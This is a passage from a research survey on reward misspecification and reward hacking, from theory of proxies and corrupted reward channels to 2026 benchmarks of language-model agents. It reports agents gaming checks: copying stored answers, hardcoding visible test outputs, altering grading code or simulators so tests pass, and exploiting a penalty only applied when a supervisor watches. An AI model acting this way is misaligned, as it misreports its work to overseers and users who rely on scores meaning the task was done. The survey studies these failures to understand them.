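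The players get these payoffs by committing in advance to let the result of the substitute game decide what they do in the original, including what they pay each other. The extra value comes partly from a move that no sensible player would choose without the agreement. In a related approach, the players jointly give their representatives goals that differ from their own. Both approaches need binding commitments, however intelligent the players are, because even two perfect reasoners may each expect the other to swerve.

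### Objectives that no reward can express

The tie between unbounded agents also assumes that the designer's preferences can be written as a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is possible. They impose five conditions on the designer's preferences between histories, including random mixtures of histories.

Four of these conditions are standard in decision theory. Given any two options, the designer must prefer one or be indifferent, and these preferences can't go in circles. A designer who prefers A to B must still do so after mixing each with the same chance of a third option. If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C must be as good as B. Together, these four conditions let the designer assign a number to every history and judge a mixture by its average.

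They also guarantee a reward of a kind, because the designer can reward each step by how much it changes that number. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition makes it possible to calculate the reward from the latest observation and action alone. It requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories only scales the strength of the designer's preference between them, by a factor between 0 and 1. If $u$ is the value of a history, $t$ is the added step and $h$ is the rest, then

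$$u(t \text{ followed by } h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor that may vary by step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they meet all five conditions.

A counterexample from David Abel and others (2021) breaks the fifth one. Suppose a robot walks back and forth between two rooms and paints each one red or blue whenever it enters. It observes only which room it is in. The designer wants the rooms to be different colours but doesn't care which room is which colour.

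Suppose a reward for each room and colour made both acceptable policies optimal. Red and blue would then have to be equally good in each room, since one optimal policy paints it red and the other paints it blue. Painting both rooms red would therefore also be optimal, which the designer doesn't want. The fifth condition fails because the first room's colour reverses the preference in the second room instead of scaling it, with red making blue better and blue making red better.

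Better memory helps this robot, but more planning power doesn't. If it can observe the last colour it used, the designer can reward it for switching. A designer who only wants good behaviour could instead reward red in the first room and blue in the second. A simple reward like this can produce behaviour the designer likes, even though no simple reward expresses the designer's full preference.

Bowling and colleagues discuss attitudes to risk as a similar case. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to take 0 or 1 more. If the designer judges the agent by its average total minus more than twice the variance, the designer wants it to take whatever brings the total to 1. The agent can do this only if it remembers what it received, and then a reward for a total of exactly 1 is enough.

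Limits on averages are harder to express. Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, making 10 deliveries a day with a 2% chance of damage, or slowly, making 5 with no risk. The designer wants as many deliveries as possible with an average risk of at most 1% a day. The best plan is to drive fast on half the days and slowly on the rest, for an average of 7.5 deliveries a day.

With a reward of 1 per delivery and a penalty for damage, fast driving is better if the penalty is below 250, and slow driving is better if it is above. At exactly 250 all mixtures are equally good, so the robot could still drive fast every day. Bowling and colleagues show that objectives with limits of this kind can violate the conditions on mixtures. Greater capability can make the problem worse. A robot that noticed only large differences in reward might mix the two speeds, but a perfect maximiser would choose one speed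 however small the difference. A reward that favours fast driving on even dates and slow driving on odd ones would solve the problem, although the designer doesn't care about dates.

### Objectives that depend on what the agent can't observe

Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to designers, who may observe more than the agent does and send it the reward as a signal. This works while the designer is watching, but at other times an agent that can't observe everything relevant needs a substitute for the objective.

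A designer who knows the environment well enough can replace the objective with its expected value given what the agent observes. Suppose a robot handles parcels from two senders and can't see inside them. Throwing a parcel saves time worth 1, but throwing a fragile one causes a loss of 10. If 20% of the first sender's parcels are fragile, throwing a parcel from that sender is worth 1 − 2 = −1 on average. If 2% of the second sender's parcels are fragile, throwing a parcel from that sender is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 on average. A robot with these rewards throws only the second sender's parcels, which is the best it can do with its sensors.

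Better planning doesn't remove the gap between this robot and one that can see inside the parcels, but better sensors can. If the designer adds a scanner but leaves the rewards as they are, the robot will still throw the second sender's fragile parcels and handle the first sender's sturdy ones slowly. The designer can use the original objective instead, because the robot can now see what is fragile. If the designer had the percentages wrong, the reward would only be a proxy, and a robot that maximised it perfectly might break more parcels than one that never threw any.

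## What if the designer can write down only an approximation of the objective?

The parcel robot's designer knew the objective, but many designers can't write theirs down, so they train the agent on a proxy reward. In the theory of unbounded agents, the best reward is the objective itself, which these designers don't have. An agent with no limits reaches the proxy's optimum, but the theory doesn't show how well that optimum serves the designer's objective.

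Suppose an answer of $L$ hundred words is worth $6L - L^2$ to its reader. The value peaks at 9 for 300 words, and an answer of more than 600 words is worse than none. The designer doesn't know the formula, but has rated answers of 50, 100, 150 and 200 words at 2.75, 5, 6.75 and 8, and decides to reward length. Length and value have a correlation of 0.99 across these four answers. Under this reward, a model that can write at most 300 words will produce the best possible answer, but a model that can write up to 1,000 words will produce an answer worth −40.

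Both models have the same proxy, but its correlation with the objective describes only the answers the designer saw, and the stronger model writes an answer unlike any of those. Having more agents to choose from can therefore leave the designer worse off, which can't happen when the designer chooses by the objective itself.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a proxy carries this risk. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

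$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy return never lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that cleans rooms. The proxy gives 1 for each room, while the designer values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at some higher figure. Take three policies:

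| The robot cleans | Proxy | Objective, kitchen worth 2 | Objective, kitchen worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the kitchen is worth 2, the pair is unhackable. The proxy doesn't distinguish between the attic and the kitchen, but the definition allows ties. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy and the objective rank the last two policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable.

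This does harm only if the robot has to choose between those two policies. If its battery lasts long enough to clean either the kitchen or the two smaller rooms, but not all three, the proxy leads it to the worse choice. With a bigger battery it could clean all three rooms, which is best under both the proxy and the true objective, so here a more capable robot does better.

Unhackable proxies are rare once an agent can act at random. Suppose the kitchen is worth 2 by the objective, and the robot always cleans the attic but tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom. This policy averages 1.5 by the proxy and 1.75 by the objective. It scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen by the proxy but lower by the objective, so the pair is now hackable.

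Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that may act at random, two rewards are hackable, meaning they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Adding potential-based shaping to the objective keeps the ranking identical, but the designer must have the objective to start with. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, because even a small neighbourhood of policies contains enough mixtures to produce a reversal.

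Finite sets of policies allow more unhackable proxies. Skalse and colleagues stated that a useful but imperfect unhackable proxy exists for any finite set with at least two distinct policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Visit counts record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The counts of two policies always lie on one line. If the designer prefers one of the two, a proxy can only rank them the same way, reverse the ranking or tie them, and none of these is both imperfect and useful.

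The definition is also strict, since it counts reversals that training would never encounter. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes that could, in principle, solve climate change instead. That would score badly by the proxy and very well by the objective, but it isn't a practical concern. They stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but strict. One of that paper's guarantees covers just two policies, a reference policy and the best one under the repaired reward. That guarantee is closer to what a designer needs to know, though a more capable agent may find a policy other than these two.

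### When the reward signal itself is wrong

Bowling and colleagues allowed the designer to observe the agent and send it the reward as a signal, but that signal can be corrupted. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish the true reward in each state from the reward the agent observes there. A household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives the maximum reading. An intelligent agent might take over the channel and send itself the maximum reward. They also treat a badly written reward as a difference between true and observed reward. Their example is a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race, much as the pacing agent collected its bonus for progress.

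An agent that maximises observed reward will go to such a state if it can find one. A more careful agent might know that the signal could be wrong and try to maximise the true reward instead. Everitt and colleagues prove that this helps little without some assumption about how the signal goes wrong.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 per step in the shower and 0.7 for baking cakes. Two worlds fit these observations:

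| | True reward in the shower | True reward for baking |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 0.7 |
| World B | 1 | 0.3 |

A robot that always bakes loses nothing in world A and 0.7 per step in world B. For a robot that always showers, the losses are reversed. A robot that splits its time equally loses 0.35 per step in either world, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. The general theorem is that every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the two worlds look the same to the robot whatever it does.

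Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by assuming that the reward signal is reliable in some states and wrong in only a limited number of others, that the agent can never get trapped, and that good states are common. Even so, an agent that reasons correctly from its observations can do almost as badly as possible in the worst case. It needs some other source of information about which rewards to trust.

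### Larger networks and hand-written proxies

These results show what can happen. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured the effects in practice as agents became more capable. Skalse and colleagues knew of no earlier peer-reviewed study devoted to reward hacking.

They used four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*, in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies. They wrote nine proxies for these tasks, each wrong in a known way. They trained agents on each proxy, scored the agents by the objective, and varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

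| Task | What is wrong with the proxy | Does the objective fall as networks grow? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No |
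| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| *Riverraid* | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes, but not abruptly |

In one traffic task, the agent controls cars joining a busy highway from a ramp. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge the cars, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks learned to keep them stopped on the ramp. Suppose 20 highway cars drive at 20 metres per second when two cars stop on the ramp, but slow to 18 when those two merge at 15. The average speed is 18.2 if the two cars stop and 17.7 if they merge, so the proxy gives a higher reward for stopping, even though it leaves the passengers in those cars stuck.

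This change in behaviour happened suddenly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition and warn that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from smaller networks.

They also tried other measures of capability. When the traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely, it scored about the same on the proxy but worse on the objective. When the epidemic agent had more test results, its score on the objective fell slightly. In *Riverraid*, training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying first raised the agent's score on the objective, then lowered it as training continued. The table lists this kind of proxy as harmless, so a proxy that does no harm with larger networks may still do harm with longer training.

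Four of the nine proxies did no harm as networks grew, so a wrong reward doesn't have to become dangerous as agents become more capable. One of the *Riverraid* proxies rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the designer wanted a high game score. Agents with larger networks shot less, but they flew better, survived much longer and earned points for passing checkpoints, so their scores rose. Even with this proxy, some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

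Most of the proxies were not obviously bad. For a given network size, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and objective under two policies, one from the first 1% of training and one with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower under the second policy but usually still high. Reward hacking occurred in some cases where the correlation was positive, though not where it was highest. Among the tasks they checked, only the merging task with average speed as the proxy had a negative correlation.

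Five of the nine proxies failed, but that doesn't estimate how often proxies fail in practice, because the researchers wrote all nine to be wrong. Whether two of the five are failures also depends on whose objective is used. The larger epidemic agents kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early. They score badly because the objective includes the political damage from restricting people before an outbreak is visible. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which is worse only for a patient who cares more about the price of insulin than the health risk.

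### Learned reward models

Developers of language models often learn the proxy from people's judgements instead of writing it by hand. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this training can go before it makes the answers worse.

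"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because human ratings are expensive. This model's score, called the gold reward, was the objective. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels and served as proxies for the gold reward.

They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured how far the choice of answers had moved from the original model's by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With $d$ as its square root, the gain in gold reward followed

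$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separately fitted constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. In both, the gold reward first rises and then falls. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, best-of-$n$ would do best at $d = 2$, which means choosing from about 150 answers. At $d = 4$ the gain would be gone, and beyond that the original model would be better. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

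Noise in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy equals the objective plus independent noise, and the objective and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, the objective rises half as much as the proxy and never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from, as in the example of rewarding length. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and a higher peak.

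The size of the language model mattered less than expected. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same, so by this measure the larger model did not exploit the proxy more.

The two studies made different comparisons, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the traffic results. Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes and compared them at the end of training. Gao and colleagues compared two models that had moved equally far from their starting points, and one was only five times the size of the other. They also point out that reward models can resemble each other, so a proxy may match the gold model better than it would match people's judgments. They warn that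 the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs were too weak to do.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same shape of curve for methods that train on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the objective, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Models with less capacity, because they were smaller or had less freedom to move from their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length, and in that respect they exploited the proxy more.

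Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data. In their model, the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread in the quality of answers, and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The part with $M$ comes from a simple limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so the designer can't do better than find the best of those that are relevant. The best of $m$ random draws from a normal distribution lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, which grows very slowly. With $p = 1$, increasing the comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million raises this ceiling by only 8%.

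They tested the formula using proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. It has no term for the agent's capability. Once $K$ exceeds the data term, more optimisation can't raise the ceiling, because the comparisons contain no more information about what people want. But all the answers came from one language model, so the experiments don't show what a more capable model would do with the same proxy.

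### Effort that the evaluation misses

Three papers from 2026 argue more broadly that proxies become worse guides as agents improve. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) starts from an economic model of employees whose employer can measure only part of their work. An agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, each with diminishing returns. The designer values all of them, but the evaluation covers only some. The agent acts partly on the evaluation and partly on the designer's values. The paper proves that the agent puts too little effort into the aspects the evaluation misses.

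In a simple case, two aspects matter equally to the designer, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent gives the unmeasured aspect half the weight of the measured one. With 1 unit of effort, it spends 0.8 on the measured aspect and 0.2 on the unmeasured one, for a total quality of 1.34 out of a possible 1.41. With 100 units, the total is 13.4 out of 14.1. If capability means the amount of effort available, the more capable agent still falls 5% short, but the designer is ten times better off. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that capability harms the designer. In this model, more effort never reduces any aspect of quality, unlike in the example of the cars that stopped on the ramp, which made things worse.

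A second theorem concerns agents that use tools, where the designer needs at least one check for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools need at least 55 checks and 100 tools need at least 5,050. A designer who can make only five checks per tool would cover 91% of that minimum with 10 tools and 10% with 100.

Wang and Huang conclude that hacking grows without bound as coverage falls. Their conclusion relies on a link between coverage and harm that their first theorem doesn't establish and that a simple case contradicts. If every check concerns an equally valuable aspect of quality and the agent's weights stay the same, the agent falls short by 1.1% with 10 tools, 3.5% with 100 and only 0.5% with 1,000. When the evaluation covers almost nothing, it diverts little of the agent's effort, and the designer's own values guide the rest. The shortfall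 would keep growing if the agent gave those values no weight, but the theorem assumes that it gives them some.

They also argue that a single overall score can cover only one aspect of quality, however good the evaluator. But in their own model, the designer's objective is a single number that depends on every aspect, so a single score can cover them all.

Wang and Huang conjecture that a more capable agent can leave the designer worse off, but they acknowledge that their proof is incomplete. They assume that evaluation gets no better as the agent's work becomes more complex, and that a strong enough agent gains more by confusing the evaluator than by working.

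### How much the designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the stronger argument that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing almost any fixed objective about outcomes will do worse than an agent that knows nothing. In its example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would do little damage, because nobody would accept its code.

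They assume that the designer fixes the proxy in advance, and that the agent then learns exactly how its environment works and maximises the proxy perfectly. They also assume that the value of one outcome tells the designer nothing about the value of any other, or about which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. To keep the expected value above a safety threshold $v$, the proxy must then carry at least

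$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{\epsilon} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-\epsilon}\right]$$

bits of information about the objective. Here $p$ is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The number $\epsilon$ is close to zero if pursuing an arbitrary goal almost always leads to outcomes of almost no value.

The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer doesn't know what will be possible. The designer is like someone who must tell a traveller where it is safe to eat without knowing which of a million towns the traveller will visit. If knowing about one restaurant doesn't help predict whether another is safe, that person has to name a safe restaurant in every town.

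The weakest step is the assumption that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. A rule such as "avoid places that failed a health inspection" covers all million towns in a few words. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a version in which similar outcomes have the same value, but the values of different groups remain unrelated. A proxy can't carry more information about people's preferences than those preferences contain, so if a modest set of principles accounts for them, a modest description would be enough.

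The bound also depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. If $v$ is 0.5, $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that one safe outcome for the coding agent could take terabytes to describe, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

The theorems show that a perfect maximiser can do worse than an agent that knows nothing, and that an agent optimising a suitable proxy to a limited extent can do better. Value by the designer's objective should therefore rise and later fall as optimisation increases, but the theorems don't locate the peak. They also don't settle the case of a model that developers train for a while and then freeze, which is how the paper describes much current practice.

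Aouad and colleagues also assume unrelated values, yet their model produces no catastrophe. An answer that no comparison covers is, on average, as good as what the language model would have written anyway, so following a useless proxy does not make the expected result worse. In Marklund and colleagues' model, it leads to an outcome far worse than the present state of the world. The first model suits an agent that chooses among ordinary answers, while the second suits one that can rearrange its surroundings.

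Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, restate what counts as a catastrophe by comparing the value of deploying no agent with the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In a small grid world, these values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 has undone half the benefit of the existing state and of the progress people would have made without the agent. Researchers can use this comparison in future studies to tell a catastrophe from a minor loss, but it doesn't predict how capable an agent must be to cause one.

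### Scores that lose information

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose the proxy compression hypothesis, which uses three forces to explain why reward hacking gets worse as models improve. First, a reward compresses many human concerns into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same. Second, training pushes the model towards behaviour that scores well without serving the objective. Third, when developers update the evaluator and the model together, this may leave the two with shared blind spots instead of removing them. They expect small shortcuts to become large failures as models grow more capable and are used more widely.

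This is a framework for organising evidence, which the survey neither proves nor tests. Its weakest step is the one from compression to hacking. If a valid proof and a fabricated one earn the same score, the model should prefer the fabricated one only if it is easier to produce, as Wang and colleagues assume. Suppose a weak model needs ten hours for a real proof and one hour for a convincing fake. If a stronger model needs only half an hour for the real proof, faking no longer saves time unless the fake has also become faster to produce, taking ten minutes, say. The hypothesis doesn't predict which of the two times will fall faster.

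## Do more capable language models exploit their rewards more?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give conflicting results, largely because they measure different things. Some measure a model's ability to find a way to score well without doing the task, while others measure its inclination to use one when it's available. A few track the effects of training on an exploitable reward, which can change both. A weak model that can't find an exploit and a strong model that won't use one both have low rates of reward hacking, but the weak model may start exploiting its reward once it improves.

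### Thirteen models with shortcuts within reach

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek tasks that could all be solved honestly, such as searching server logs, training a small classifier and speeding up a program. The models worked in a closed environment with a command line, and their instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. Thaman used fixed rules to search the record of each run for exploits, such as reading answers stored near the task, inventing results for skipped steps or altering the code that measures success. Thaman also checked 100 runs by hand and found that the rules had wrongly flagged three and missed no exploits.

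| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
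| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Capability, measured as the share of tasks solved, correlates only weakly with the exploit rate across all 13 models (about 0.26). Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share, yet Opus 4.5 never used an exploit on the standard tasks and o3 used one in more than a tenth of cases. In one task, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two commands, where an honest solution takes about eight. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task honestly, so it had been able to do the work without the shortcut.

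Training is a more likely explanation for the differences. DeepSeek built V3 and R1-Zero from the same pretrained model, then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times V3's, and the gap appeared in all four families of tasks. But R1-Zero both had more reinforcement learning and missed the examples of good behaviour that V3 saw, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

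Thaman finds that at each of the four developers, the model that relies more on reinforcement learning for reasoning exploits its reward more often. The Anthropic comparison is between 3.7 Sonnet and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, which solved more tasks and exploited its reward less. Whatever made 3.7 Sonnet cheat therefore does not necessarily increase with ability.

The samples are small. Each model attempted 40 separate task instances and 35 chains of linked tasks. If every instance has six scored steps, each model has about 275 results, so V3's rate comes from about two exploits and R1-Zero's from about 38. These samples are large enough to tell those two models apart, but not to rank V3 against GPT-4o. Thaman also reports rates within single families, as low as 0.4% for V3. One exploit would be more than 1% of a family's results, so those breakdowns deserve little weight.

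### When honest work gets harder

The harder variants kept the same shortcuts but had more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, so a typical honest solution took 23 commands instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, though the increases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were too small to be statistically significant on their own.

This fits the earlier example of real and fabricated proofs, in which faking was the better strategy only while it was quicker than honest work. It also shows why a low rate of cheating on easy tasks is weak evidence that a model will remain disinclined to cheat. People give more capable models harder tasks, so the rate in use could stay the same or rise even if each task becomes easier for the models.

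Longer tasks had a similar effect. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps and rose sharply at five. The fifth step is the first that the graders check against data the model can't see, so the model can no longer confirm that its work is right. Thaman suggests that this makes shortcuts more attractive.

Thaman also hardened the environment by checking each step, protecting the grading code and limiting which files the models could read. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. These changes removed opportunities for exploits, but the experiment doesn't show whether models trained in the hardened environment would look for new ones, because Thaman tested finished models and did not train them further.

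### Why a weak model can look like a cheat

Another benchmark, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), supports the opposite conclusion. It asked coding agents to write 30 programs, ranging from a small file parser to the core of an operating system. The agents received a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests then combined the features, as a real user would. For a database, for instance, the visible tests check joining and grouping tables separately, and a hidden test does both in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, so a correct program passes both sets of tests.

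They measure reward hacking by the gap

$$\Delta = \text{share of visible tests passed} - \text{share of hidden tests passed}.$$

Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. The stronger models, as ranked by a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, though none reached zero.

A gap between visible and hidden test scores can arise without any cheating, and it can shrink as skill grows. Suppose an honest but imperfect programmer writes features that each work 95% of the time, and each visible test needs one feature while each hidden test needs five. If failures are independent, the program passes 95% of the visible tests and $0.95^5$, or about 77%, of the hidden ones, a gap of 18 points. An honest programmer whose features work 99% of the time has a gap of 4 points.

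Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from features that worked alone but not together, or from unusual cases that the program handled badly. Weaker models produced more programs with these failures. The benchmark therefore shows that stronger models do more of what the user wants at the same visible score. This matters to a designer, but it provides little evidence of how inclined the models are to cheat.

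The exploits that did occur could be extreme. In one run, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. It first wrote a real one, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, it wrote a program that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure that chose among the agent's attempts kept the second program because it scored higher on the visible tests.

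More searching didn't reliably close the gap and often made the worst cases worse. The 90th-percentile gap also rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explains only about a fifth of the variation. Both benchmarks find more trouble when the work is longer or harder.

Better tests help if the agent can meet their requirements. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but rose by 25 points for the compiler. The researchers suggest that the database agent had lacked only the signal these tests provided, while the compiler agent struggled to meet the extra demands.

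### Language models in small grid worlds

Outsiders can't fully inspect how the models in either benchmark were trained. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used simple grid worlds where they could also do the training themselves. In each world, the agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden reward measures how well it does what the designer wants. In *Boat Race*, the designer wants the agent to complete laps of a circuit, but the agent gets the visible reward for entering marked squares in the right direction, so it can collect that reward by going back and forth over one square.

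Without further training, GPT-5-mini fell into the back-and-forth loop in some runs and averaged 12.7 on the hidden reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 48.4, close to the best possible score. Here the model that reasoned at length did what the designer wanted, whereas in Thaman's tests the reasoning models tended to exploit their rewards more.

These scores are poor measures of what the models are inclined to do, because nobody had told the models what the designer wanted. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. A model could also score well by accident. In a world that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did so because it mistook the off switch for an object to collect and walked into it.

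Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, all four did badly and showed no gap of this kind. After training, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters both found the loop in *Boat Race* and stayed in it, earning about 22 on the visible reward and about 0 on the hidden one.

Getting better at earning the visible reward would not necessarily get the models out of the loop. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24 on that reward with its laps, hardly more than the loop earns. Laps therefore had almost no advantage in training, which reinforced whichever behaviour the model happened to try first.

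In *Absent Supervisor*, the short route crosses a square that the designer wants the agent to avoid, but the visible reward penalises crossing it only when a supervisor is present. The 7-billion-parameter model scored about 25 on the visible reward and 10 on the hidden one in two of three runs, and the third run stalled. The 14-billion-parameter model scored about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden one. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap between the two rewards as narrower for the larger model, although these rounded figures give a gap of 15 for both models. The designer did better with the larger model, even though it still exploited the missing penalty.

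This result is milder than the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues saw in some of their tasks as networks grew. It covers a narrow range of model sizes, and the largest model's training in these two worlds stopped before it had finished learning. Çağatan and Zhao also tried encouraging exploration, giving the models a longer record of their own moves, and assigning credit step by step, but none of these removed the exploits.

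### Learning to predict the evaluator

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) tracked how a model's ability and inclination change during training. The main model, with 14 billion parameters, learned to solve programming problems. Its reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. A complete set, which the model did not train on at first, measured whether its programs worked.

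To measure ability separately from behaviour, they showed the model a fixed collection of programs at each stage of training. They asked it whether each program solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it anyway, and what would explain the difference. Two other language models rated the answers. The model became good at these questions in stages:

| What the model could do or did | Training step |
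|---|---|
| Judge whether a program was correct | 27 |
| Predict what the tests would accept | 47 |
| Explain how to exploit a weakness | 103 |
| Exploit the weaknesses regularly | 164 |

The share of the model's programs that really worked peaked at 49% around step 100 and later fell to 12%, while the incomplete tests accepted 86%. By the end, about 65% of its programs were hacks. In its reasoning, the model usually defended such programs as correct solutions at step 40, but by step 200 it usually acknowledged that they failed the task.

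The model's answers predicted later hacking better than its hacking rate alone did. Some versions that hacked less than 5% of the time but did well on all three questions were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. Versions that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but did poorly on the questions reached only 25%.

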